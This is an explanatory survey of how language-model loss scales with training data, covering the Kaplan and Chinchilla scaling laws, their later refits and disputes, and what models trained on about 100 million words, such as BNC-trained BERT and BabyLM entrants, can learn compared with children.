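The experiments of the 2000s showed that more text improved word choice and translation, but each result applied to one task. From 2017, researchers trained neural language models on different amounts of text and compared their loss, which doesn't depend on a particular task. They found that loss follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in text lowers the loss by about the same percentage. Developers fit formulas called scaling laws to such results and use them to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on.

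### First measurements with recurrent networks

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured these curves at the Chinese search company Baidu. They shuffled the One Billion Word Benchmark and trained recurrent networks on subsets of 0.1 to 40 percent of it, or very roughly 1 million to 400 million words. The BNC's 100 million words fall inside this range. All the models used the same 10,000-word vocabulary and were tested on the same text. For each subset, the researchers searched for the model size with the lowest loss, because a model too small for its text would hide the benefit of more text.

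Loss was proportional to the amount of text raised to the power of −0.066. Doubling the text lowered the loss by about 4.5 percent, and a tenfold increase lowered it by 14 percent. A quite different recurrent network gave nearly the same exponent. Adding layers raised the loss by 1.5 percent for every amount of text but did not change the exponent. Statistical theory had predicted an exponent of −0.5 or −1. At −0.5, a tenfold increase in text would have lowered the loss by 68 percent.

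The researchers expected the power law to hold only in the middle of the curve. With very little text, a model can only guess, and with enough text, its loss must reach a floor because no model can predict language perfectly. None of the real tasks they tested came near that floor. They also thought Banko and Brill's 2001 error rates looked like a power law, though over three orders of magnitude of training data, a power law is hard to distinguish from the steady gains in accuracy that Banko and Brill described.

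### OpenAI's scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers at OpenAI. They varied the model from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and the text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, all from an enlarged version of WebText. Most runs used the same tokenizer, the same context of 1,024 tokens and the same batch size, about half a million tokens for each update of the parameters. To isolate the effect of data, they trained one design with about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text, and stopped each run when the loss on test text no longer fell. The fitted formula is:

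L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

Here D is the number of tokens in the dataset. The formula gives a loss of 3.4 nats for a dataset as large as the BNC and 2.1 nats for the full 23 billion tokens. Each tenfold increase in D lowers the loss by 20 percent, if the model is large enough to benefit. If only the model or only the dataset grows, the gains diminish.

This formula predicts that loss approaches zero as the dataset grows, which Kaplan and colleagues knew was impossible. They also calculated that their laws for data and compute would contradict each other at around a trillion tokens and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to fail by then. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but DeepMind used nearly as much compute to train Gopher less than two years later.

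### The Chinchilla formula

DeepMind's experiments were larger and produced a formula with a floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The text came from one collection, and no run used all of it, so the models saw hardly any repeated text. For each run the researchers also matched the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, to the planned length of training. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

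L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss after training, for a model with N parameters that has processed D tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. It corresponds to the unpredictability of the text itself.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss due to the limited number of parameters. A sets how large this term is, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as models grow.
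- B/Dᵇ is the extra loss due to the limited amount of text and the limited number of updates that training on it allows. B and b work in the same way as A and a.

Two sets of constants are in use. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the original results from the positions and colours of points on a published chart, and fitted the same formula to 240 of them.

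| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original constants fit the data worse because the fitting program mistakenly averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The result was so small that the program stopped before it had found the best values. The DeepMind researchers confirmed this. Their published confidence intervals were also far too narrow, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. The paper also rounded b to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13 percent too large at 100 billion tokens. The more precise values in the table come from comments in the paper's source files.

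### From the BNC to 36 trillion tokens

With the original constants, the data term for the BNC is 410.7 / (125 million)^0.2849, or about 2.0 nats.

| Tokens | Data term, original constants | Data term, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million (BNC) | 2.03 | 2.28 |
| 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla, LLaMA) | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| 15 trillion (Llama 3) | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| 36 trillion (Qwen3) | 0.056 | 0.023 |

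Expanding the training data from the BNC to 1.4 trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 2 nats, which makes the typical probability of the right token seven to nine times higher. Expanding it to 15 trillion tokens raises that probability by another 4 to 7 percent, and a further increase to 36 trillion adds only 1 or 2 percent.

Each tenfold increase in data cuts the data term of the loss by the same share, 48 percent with the original constants and 57 percent with the refitted ones. The resulting drop in loss, measured in nats, is therefore roughly half the previous one each time.

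| Tenfold increase in tokens | Gain in nats, original constants | Gain in nats, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million to 1.25 billion | 0.97 | 1.30 |
| 1.25 billion to 12.5 billion | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 12.5 billion to 125 billion | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 125 billion to 1.25 trillion | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 1.25 trillion to 12.5 trillion | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The BNC figure is only an illustration, because even the shortest run in the experiments used 40 times as many tokens as the corpus contains. When Besiroglu and colleagues included the five results they had left out, b rose to 0.452, which would make the BNC's data term 2.7 nats instead of 2.3. The formula also applies to a single pass through the text, but anyone training on so small a corpus would repeat it. Kaplan and colleagues did train on datasets of this size and repeated the text. Their formula gives a total loss of 3.4 nats for the BNC,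 compared with 3.7 or 4.1 from the Chinchilla formula with a model of unlimited size. These differences in training may explain the lower figure, although the test texts and tokenizers also differed.

The three larger sizes are also outside the range. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are about 70 times the longest run, and at that size the estimates from the two sets of constants differ by more than a factor of two. With either set, the remaining gain is small compared with the gains up to a trillion tokens.

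### How much text a given amount of compute calls for

The usual rule for training compute, C = 6ND, comes from Kaplan and colleagues. It leaves out the compute used to compare each token with the others in its context. By their estimate, this matters only when the number of tokens in the context is more than about 12 times the network's width, which is around 100,000 tokens for a model like Chinchilla.

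Under this rule a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the parameters must halve the tokens. To find the best split, replace D in the loss formula with C/6N and look for the value of N at which the loss is lowest. There, the slope is zero, which gives the condition:

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

If the two exponents are equal, the best split of compute makes the parameter term and the data term equal, because if one term were larger, moving compute towards it would lower the total. In general, the best number of tokens grows as compute to the power of a/(a + b), and the best number of parameters as compute to the power of b/(a + b). With equal exponents, both powers are one half, so data should grow with the square root of compute. The refitted constants give powers of 0.49 for data and 0.51 for parameters.

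Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best split in two ways that didn't depend on the formula. In the first, they trained each model size for four lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, and found the size at the bottom of each budget's U-shaped curve of loss against model size. Both methods gave powers very close to one half, and about 20 tokens per parameter. The formula's refitted constants also imply about 20 tokens per parameter, but the original ones imply about 70.

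Training a model with N parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, so the number of tokens is 20 × √(C/120). For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, this gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Using a hundred times as much compute would require ten times as much text.

DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With the refitted constants, Gopher's parameter term is 0.05 nats and its data term is 0.13, while both of Chinchilla's are about 0.08. Chinchilla's predicted loss is therefore about 0.03 nats lower. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 for Gopher. On BIG-bench, another large set of tasks, it averaged 65.1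 percent, compared with 54.4 for Gopher.

DeepMind had also changed the optimiser, the tokenizer and the proportions of the text sources, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled, and it was the only one at that scale. But the gains were broad, and the smaller model needed much less compute to run.

### Why OpenAI recommended less data

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73, and the best amount of text as compute to the power of 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". According to their fitted curves, the best use of Gopher's training compute would have been a model of roughly 500 billion parameters trained on about 180 billion tokens.

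Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and OpenAI's to the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss. OpenAI had scheduled the lowering for runs of about 130 billion tokens, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been if the run had been planned to end at that point.

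Two later studies found other causes. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues approximated OpenAI's set-up and then changed it step by step, using over 900 training runs. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a filtered part of Common Crawl.

| Set-up | Power of compute with which the best model size grows |
|---|---|
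| OpenAI's set-up, approximated | 0.84 |
| Counting the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate reduction to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and other settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The starting value is comparable with the 0.88 that OpenAI measured before correcting for batch size. OpenAI had left the last layer out of its compute count, which hardly matters for a large model but misses up to 90 percent of the computation in the smallest. In every run, the learning rate rose gradually over the first 1.6 billion tokens, a period called the warm-up. Small models needed extra text to get through it, so the best amount of text seemed to start high and grow slowly. DeepMind had explained the difference by the way the learning rate was later reduced, but matching that reduction to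 each run had little effect.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. OpenAI's parameter counts excluded the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token in the vocabulary. Embeddings make up much of a small model but little of a large one, so the rest of the model grows faster than the whole. Pearce and Song rewrote the Chinchilla formula without embeddings, applied it to models of the sizes OpenAI had used, and got a power of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters and found a power of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

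The two studies differ on how much each cause contributed, but both attribute the largest part of the old disagreement to what OpenAI counted and find that the learning-rate schedule had little effect. Neither trained a model with more than about 900 million parameters, so they are stronger evidence about the cause of the disagreement than about whether the square-root rule holds for the largest models.

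### Practice after 2022

Before Chinchilla, developers of large models mostly added parameters and kept the training text at around 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and Gopher on 1.1. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was trained on 0.5. DeepMind estimated that a model the size of GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as OpenAI used.

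Meta's largest LLaMA model of 2023, with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, was close to the Chinchilla ratio. Developers soon trained smaller models on far more tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of about 1,900 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A smaller model trained on more data can reach the same loss and is cheaper to run, but the Chinchilla rule doesn't account for the cost of running a model. The rule therefore explains the jump from 300 billion tokens to over a trillion better than the later growth to 15 trillion and more.

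### Does the ratio of 20 still hold?

DeepMind's data still support a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla paper listed model sizes that didn't quite match its description of the models, so *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeated the fit with three sets of parameter counts. The ratio stayed near 20 each time, falling by at most about one token per parameter with each tenfold increase in compute. This makes the original result more credible but doesn't test it on newer text or models.

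The best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for newer text. In experiments with two recent collections of filtered web text, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that 10 to 12 tokens per parameter were best, with no clear trend as compute grew. The lack of a trend supports the square-root rule, but the ratio is below 20. Better text may be the reason, since DeepSeek's researchers found in 2024 that cleaner data favours larger models trained on fewer tokens. But this explanation is uncertain, because different ways of selecting the text gave similar ratios in the 2025 experiments.

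Many of the largest recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This makes the ratio of tokens to parameters harder to apply. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), accuracy on reasoning tasks was highest at about 20 tokens per parameter, counting all the parameters, but accuracy on tasks that depend on memorised facts kept rising as the ratio fell. At a fixed ratio, reasoning improved when more of the parameters were active for each token, so a single ratio can't describe these models.

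Researchers also question the fitting methods. Czech and colleagues (2026), cited in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), argue that DeepMind's second method introduces systematic errors by fitting parabolas to the U-shaped curves. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one. In one set of tests, the two were about equally accurate far outside the fitted range when fitted to all the available runs, but with a reduced set the Chinchilla formula's error was six times as large. A variant of both formulas narrowed that gap considerably. Even with DeepMind's own data, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter could be best for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. At 10²⁶ FLOP, that range is roughly 8 to 26 trillion tokens.

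### Why loss might follow a power law

One theory is based on language having a few very common patterns and a great many rare ones. A model learns the common patterns from a little text. More text lets it learn rarer ones, but each of these helps with fewer of the tokens it will meet later. If the frequencies of the patterns follow a power law, the total frequency of the patterns not yet learned also falls as a power law as the data grows, and so does the remaining error. Hutter worked this out in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021). In his simplest model, the Chinchilla data exponents of 0.28 to 0.37 would require pattern frequency to fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.4 to 1.6. Word frequencies fall more slowly, with an exponent close to 1, so the patterns would have to be something other than single words, perhaps facts or combinations of words.

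*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the loss curve from Zipf's law for word frequencies. Zipf's law leads to a power law for how vocabulary grows with the length of a text, then to one for how the text's total information grows, and finally to the scaling law. Each step needs its own assumptions, so the derivation shows only that Zipf's law could explain the loss curve.

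Better evidence comes from a theory that predicts the exponent in advance. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the statistical connection between tokens fades with distance, and how much less uncertain the next token becomes as the context gets longer. Distant words are only weakly connected, so a model presumably needs more text to make use of them. From these two measurements alone, the researchers closely predicted how fast the loss fell for small transformers. They tested the prediction only on WikiText and TinyStories (a collection of simple children's stories), which are both far smaller and more uniform than a web-scale training set.

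The other main theory concerns the dimension of the data, the number of independent ways examples can differ. A network estimates the answer for a new example from similar examples in training. Along a line, ten times as many examples lie ten times as close together, but in 50 dimensions they lie only about 5 percent closer, so the error falls more slowly when the data have more dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan proposed a version of this theory in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), and *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) developed it further. The best support comes from artificial data, where researchers can set the dimension and check the exponent. The dimension of text is much harder to measure, so the theory is harder to test for language models.

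Both theories attribute the exponent to the data rather than the network. Both therefore fit Hestness and colleagues' finding that very different recurrent networks had nearly the same exponent, so that finding does not favor either theory. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) still treats it as a popular suggestion, rather than an established result, that power laws in the data cause those in the loss.

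### What loss does not tell about abilities

Loss is an average in which every token counts equally, so it can hide changes that matter to users. Suppose a model learns a fact that determines one token in every million, and its probability for that token rises from 1 percent to nearly 100. The average loss falls by less than 0.000005 nats, too little to notice, but the model can now answer a question it could not answer before. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might conceal apparently sudden changes in ability, and left open whether lower loss would keep improving performance on useful tasks.

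Chinchilla's results show that loss is only loosely connected to performance on other measures. Its predicted loss was 0.03 nats lower than Gopher's, and it scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU, though other changes to the model may have contributed. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and matched it in two, but did worse in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. A scaling law fitted to average loss could not have predicted which subjects would improve. Chinchilla was also no less likely than Gopher to produce toxic text.

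## What models learn from 100 million words

Scaling laws predict the loss of a model trained on a corpus as small as the BNC, but not what the model can do. To find out, several groups have trained neural models on about 100 million words and tested them for particular abilities. The models learned most of English grammar but few facts and little common sense.

### A BERT trained on the BNC

Samuel and colleagues at the University of Oslo compared their BNC model with Google's BERT, which was trained on 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and books. They kept the model about the same size, with 98 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, and trained it on the same number of tokens, about 130 billion. They also improved the network's design and the training settings. To separate the effect of these improvements from that of the text, they trained the new design again on 100 million words drawn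 at random from Wikipedia and books.

They used four kinds of test:

- GLUE is a set of tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive or whether two sentences mean the same. Researchers first fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples of each task.
- HANS consists of sentence pairs on which a model gives the wrong answer if it relies on shortcuts, such as counting shared words.
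- In edge probing, researchers leave the model unchanged and train a small program to work out grammatical labels from the numbers inside it.
- BLiMP has 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, of which only one is grammatical. The model is right if it gives that one the higher probability.

| Test (scores out of 100) | No pre-training | BERT, 3.3 billion words | New design, Wikipedia and books, 100 million words | New design, BNC | New design, BNC, hiding spans |
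|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four GLUE tasks | 68.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| HANS | 49.7 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 64.4 | 65.6 |
| Edge probing | 73.1 | 93.8 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| BLiMP | 50.0 | 84.2 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 |

Trained on a random sample of 100 million words from the kinds of text that Google had used, the new design equalled BERT on GLUE, beat it on edge probing and fell about two points short on BLiMP. Better methods therefore made up for nearly all of the missing text. Switching to the BNC added 0.4 points on GLUE and 1.4 on BLiMP, which Samuel and colleagues attributed to the careful selection of its texts. The evidence for this is weak, because the BNC model averaged slightly less than the random-sample model, 73.6 against 74.0, across the 14 tasks they used from GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Each score comes from a single pre-training run, so small differences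 may be chance.

Changes in method had effects of similar size. Training the model to fill in hidden spans (short runs of neighbouring tokens) instead of single tokens added another point on GLUE. The new design lost 1.4 points on the largest GLUE task when it used BERT's value for weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters from growing large. Samuel and colleagues suspect that earlier models did badly on small corpora partly because nobody had tuned such settings for them.

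The BNC model's lead on HANS is doubtful because another team had measured BERT at 69.0, higher than any of the BNC models. More seriously, nobody trained the new design on 3.3 billion words. The experiment therefore shows that better methods can compensate for having a thirtieth of the text, but not how much the new design would have gained from the rest.

### Why a small corpus did not save computation

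Training the BNC model took about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. This is about 10 percent less than BERT took, only because the BNC model is slightly smaller. The training part of the corpus has 131 million tokens, so training on 131 billion tokens took about 1,000 passes through it. Google trained BERT with about 40 passes through its training set.

A single pass through the BNC would have taken a thousandth of the computation, but the model would have learned very little from it, partly because it predicts only 15 percent of the tokens on each pass. Even in 1,000 passes, it predicts each token only about 150 times.

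Halving the number of passes through the corpus from 1,000 to 500 made almost no difference to the scores, and doubling it to 2,000 brought no clear gain. At 250 passes, the GLUE score fell from 88.2 to 87.5. A small corpus takes less work to collect, but training each model still took about 8 hours on 128 graphics chips.

### Learning curves from 1 million to 30 billion words

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2021), Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues tested models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books, with three models for each amount. They compared these with RoBERTa, a later version of BERT trained on about 30 billion words.

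Edge probing showed that the models learned grammatical features first. With about 10 million words of text, they made 90 percent of the possible improvement on features such as a word's part of speech. They needed more text to learn features of meaning, such as who did what to whom, and were still improving slightly on these after 100 million words.

BLiMP gives more detail about grammar. The table shows the average score of the three models for each amount of text, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 preprint. It also includes the BNC model that Samuel and colleagues trained by hiding spans of text.

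| Part of grammar (percent correct) | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 30 billion | BNC model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 67 tasks | 58.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 84.2 | 88.6 |
| Determiner and noun ("these books") | 60.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 92.2 |
| Subject and verb ("the books are") | 53.2 | 77.5 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 90.9 |
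| Gaps ("What did the cat chase?") | 61.4 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 90.1 | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Islands | 49.3 | 50.6 | 62.0 | 66.5 | 80.7 | 74.3 | 84.9 |
| Quantifiers ("more than two") | 65.8 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 69.8 | 74.1 | 86.6 |

Models need little text to learn agreement between a determiner and its noun, because it usually involves nearby words and occurs in most sentences. They need more text to learn rules that relate words far apart. In "What did the cat chase?", "what" is the object of "chase", which leaves a gap after the verb. Islands are parts of a sentence that cannot contain such a gap, which is why "What did she laugh because he broke?" is ungrammatical.

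By 100 million words, Zhang and colleagues' models had made about half of their eventual gain on gaps and 40 percent of it on islands. These scores don't support the claim by Zhang and colleagues, presumably based on fitted curves, that 90 percent of the possible improvement on both comes before 100 million words. Quantifiers stayed difficult even with 30 billion words. In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, Pérez-Mayos and colleagues (2021) also found that models trained on more text know more grammar overall but do not always do better on each part of it.

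With 100 million words of Wikipedia and books, the new design of Samuel and colleagues scored 82.0 on BLiMP. The older design that Zhang and colleagues tested needed a billion words from similar sources to reach 81.8. On this test, better methods made up for having about a tenth as much text. Longer training may explain part of the difference, since the models that Zhang and colleagues tested had stopped training once their predictions on held-out text no longer improved.

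Models needed much more text to learn facts than to learn grammar. Zhang and colleagues tested factual knowledge with LAMA, a set of over 50,000 statements with a blank to fill, including people's places of birth. Most scores rose fastest after 100 million words, and many were still rising at 30 billion. Models needed still more text to learn common sense. On a test where the model must use knowledge of how the world works to decide what a pronoun refers to, scores rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Improvement on most of the SuperGLUE tasks was also fastest above 1 billion words. This order is plausible because a rule of grammar applies to thousands of sentences in a small corpus, while a particular fact may appear once or never.

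RoBERTa had more text than BERT, but it also processed 16 times as many tokens during training. In a Google T5 experiment that held the number of tokens processed at 34 billion, models with only about 500 million distinct tokens did about as well on SuperGLUE as models with the full amount. Longer training may therefore account for some of the later gains that Zhang and colleagues found on these tasks.

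Training on 100 million words does not seem to be enough for common sense, judging by the BNC models, which made at least 250 passes over the corpus. On COPA, where a model chooses between two possible causes or effects of an event, different versions scored between 54 and 72 percent, and guessing would score 50. These scores are imprecise because the test set used here has only 100 questions.

### The BabyLM Challenge

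Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, have tried many more methods on this amount of text. Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) announced the challenge in *Call for Papers*, for researchers interested in small models and in how people learn language. The Strict track allows 100 million words of training text, and the Strict-Small track allows 10 million.

The organisers supply a corpus meant to resemble what children hear. Over half of the 2023 version was transcribed or scripted speech, and film subtitles were the largest source. About 8 million words, or 8 percent, came from the spoken part of the BNC.

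The first round drew 162 models from 31 teams, as Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. ELC-BERT, a version of the design Samuel and colleagues had developed for the BNC, won both tracks.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE and SuperGLUE | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa | 30 billion words | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
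| ELC-BERT, Strict | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Organisers' best model, Strict | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| ELC-BERT, Strict-Small | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Organisers' best model, Strict-Small | 10 million words | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

ELC-BERT did better with 10 million words than the organisers' best model did with 100 million, so in this case improving the methods helped more than using ten times as much text. The winner also scored higher overall than Llama 2, but that comparison is misleading.

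ELC-BERT's overall lead depends on MSGS, without which Llama 2 would have come out slightly ahead. MSGS measures whether a model prefers grammatical explanations to superficial ones. Researchers fine-tune the model on sentences whose labels have two possible explanations. For example, every sentence with the label 1 contains both an adjective and the word "the". They then test the model on sentences with only one of the two, to see which rule it learned. A preference for grammar is useful, but it reveals little about how much a model knows.

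The teams also fine-tuned their small models on labelled examples of the GLUE tasks, whereas Llama 2 got only a few examples in its prompt. The organisers removed every test item containing a word that appeared less than twice in the 10-million-word corpus, so a larger vocabulary gave Llama 2 no advantage.

Many teams tried curriculum learning, or presenting text in a planned order, such as from simple to difficult, but it rarely helped. Models trained on text and other material, such as images or sound, generally did worse than models trained on text alone.

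In the 2024 round, described in *The 2nd BabyLM Challenge* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024), teams could choose their own text within the word limits. The strongest method was GPT-BERT, which combines predicting the next word with filling in hidden ones. The organisers found that models with more compute tended to score higher, which favoured well-funded teams. Since 2025 they have limited Strict models to processing 1 billion words and Strict-Small models to 100 million, or about ten passes through the training text. The BNC model of Samuel and colleagues, which made 1,000 passes, would far exceed this limit. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, add that hundreds of passes are an implausible model of how children learn.

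*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner of the Strict-Small track on language tasks changes which words it hides as training proceeds. That year the organisers also let small models learn by interacting with a larger one, but none of these beat the best models trained on text alone. Models that also learned from images did not beat the organisers' own models.

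The 2026 round adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and its workshop is due in late October. A separate competition for Chinese had 18 teams, and the top two were again BERT-type models, according to *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026).

### How many words a child hears

The BabyLM limit of 100 million words is based on recordings of American families by Gilkerson and colleagues, who estimated that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. That comes to 24 to 84 million by age 12, which the organisers rounded up. Other papers use different figures. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) gives 13,000 words a day, also from Gilkerson and colleagues. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses 30,000 a day, from an older study by Hart and Risley. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from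 language models* (2024) takes a million words a month as a loose upper limit.

| Estimate | Words a year | Years to hear 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Gilkerson and colleagues, low end | 2 million | 50 |
| 13,000 words a day | 4.7 million | 21 |
| Gilkerson and colleagues, high end | 7 million | 14 |
| 30,000 words a day | 11 million | 9 |
| 1 million words a month | 12 million | 8 |

The BNC therefore contains about as many words as a person hears in 8 to 50 years. At the fastest of these rates, a person would need about a million years to hear the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. Children also learn most grammar long before they have heard 100 million words. By age three, American children have heard 10 to 33 million words, according to *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), and between three and five they mostly follow the rules for forming questions.

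These totals are not a direct comparison of learning ability. *Construction Grammar and Language Models* (2023) calls the comparison unfair to both sides. Children also see and touch the things people talk about, and adults direct their attention. Models lack that help, but they receive plain text, while children have to learn from speech or signs, as *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out. Models can also go through every sentence many times.

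The kind of language matters as well. *How poor is the stimulus?* tested models trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A learner who relied on word order might move "is", the first auxiliary verb, and get "Is the dog that barking can swim?" The models favoured rules based on word order, which lead to an error that children very rarely make. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on recordings of individual children's surroundings. With more text, these models improved reasonably well on grammar but less on meaning and knowledge of the world, and results varied considerably from child to child.

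Children also seem to learn differently from models over time. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) compared how vocabulary grows as children and models receive more language. Children gain more and more from each additional amount of language, while models gain at a constant proportional rate, even when they learn from speech addressed to children. This could help explain why children need so much less language than models, but it doesn't identify what makes children more efficient.

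### What 100 million words are enough for

A model trained on 100 million words can learn common agreement rules about as well as people do and score within five points of people on BLiMP as a whole. It can also match BERT on several language tasks if it makes many passes through the text and is given labelled examples of each task.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on 100 million words that can reliably learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The BabyLM organisers tested their own models for this ability in 2023, and the models often did no better than chance. Gul and colleagues still listed it as an open problem in 2026. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), both the entrants' models and the organisers' own also scored close to chance on a test of basic world knowledge.

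Better methods may narrow these gaps, as they did for grammar. They can help less with facts, because a model can't learn a fact that is neither in its training text nor implied by it. A model trained only on the BNC, for example, couldn't learn about events after 1994.

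## What changed in models trained on web-scale text

Models trained on billions or trillions of tokens have abilities that nobody has found in a model trained on 100 million words, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the text. Most of the evidence comes from existing models, whose developers rarely increased the amount of text alone. GPT-3 was trained on at least 14 times as much text as GPT-2, but it also had over 100 times as many parameters and used far more compute, so comparing the two models cannot separate the effects of these changes. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a discussion about GPT-3, reports that participants credited its new abilities to the combination of a larger model and more data.

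Comparisons within a single model show the effect of training data more clearly than comparisons between models. For example, ten documents in a training set may mention one fact, while ten thousand mention another. If the model knows only the second fact, its parameter count and training compute can't explain the difference, because they are the same for both. This method works for facts and memorised passages, but it is much harder to apply to reading comprehension or reasoning because researchers cannot easily count the passages that teach these abilities.

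### Tasks without task-specific training

Developers normally trained GPT-1 and BERT further on labelled examples of each task. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested GPT-2 in the zero-shot setting, meaning without this further training. They presented each task as the beginning of a text and took the model's continuation as its answer. For reading comprehension, the text was a passage followed by questions about it.

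GPT-2 scored 55 F1 on CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages. F1 measures, from 0 to 100, how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four earlier systems trained on over 127,000 examples of the task. The LAMBADA test measures how accurately a model predicts the last word of a passage, using passages that people can complete only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. Earlier language models had reached 19 percent accuracy. GPT-2 reached 53 percent, and 63 percent when the researchers ruled out very common words as answers.

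Radford and his co-authors suggested that the models learned these tasks from the text, because web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of them. In one WebText article, for example, a man quotes "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and the English translation follows in brackets. A model that learns to predict the translation is learning to translate. The researchers called this idea speculation, and their main comparison did not test it. They trained four models of different sizes on the same WebText data, so the rise in LAMBADA accuracy from 46 percent for the smallest to 63 percent for the largest measures the effect of model size.

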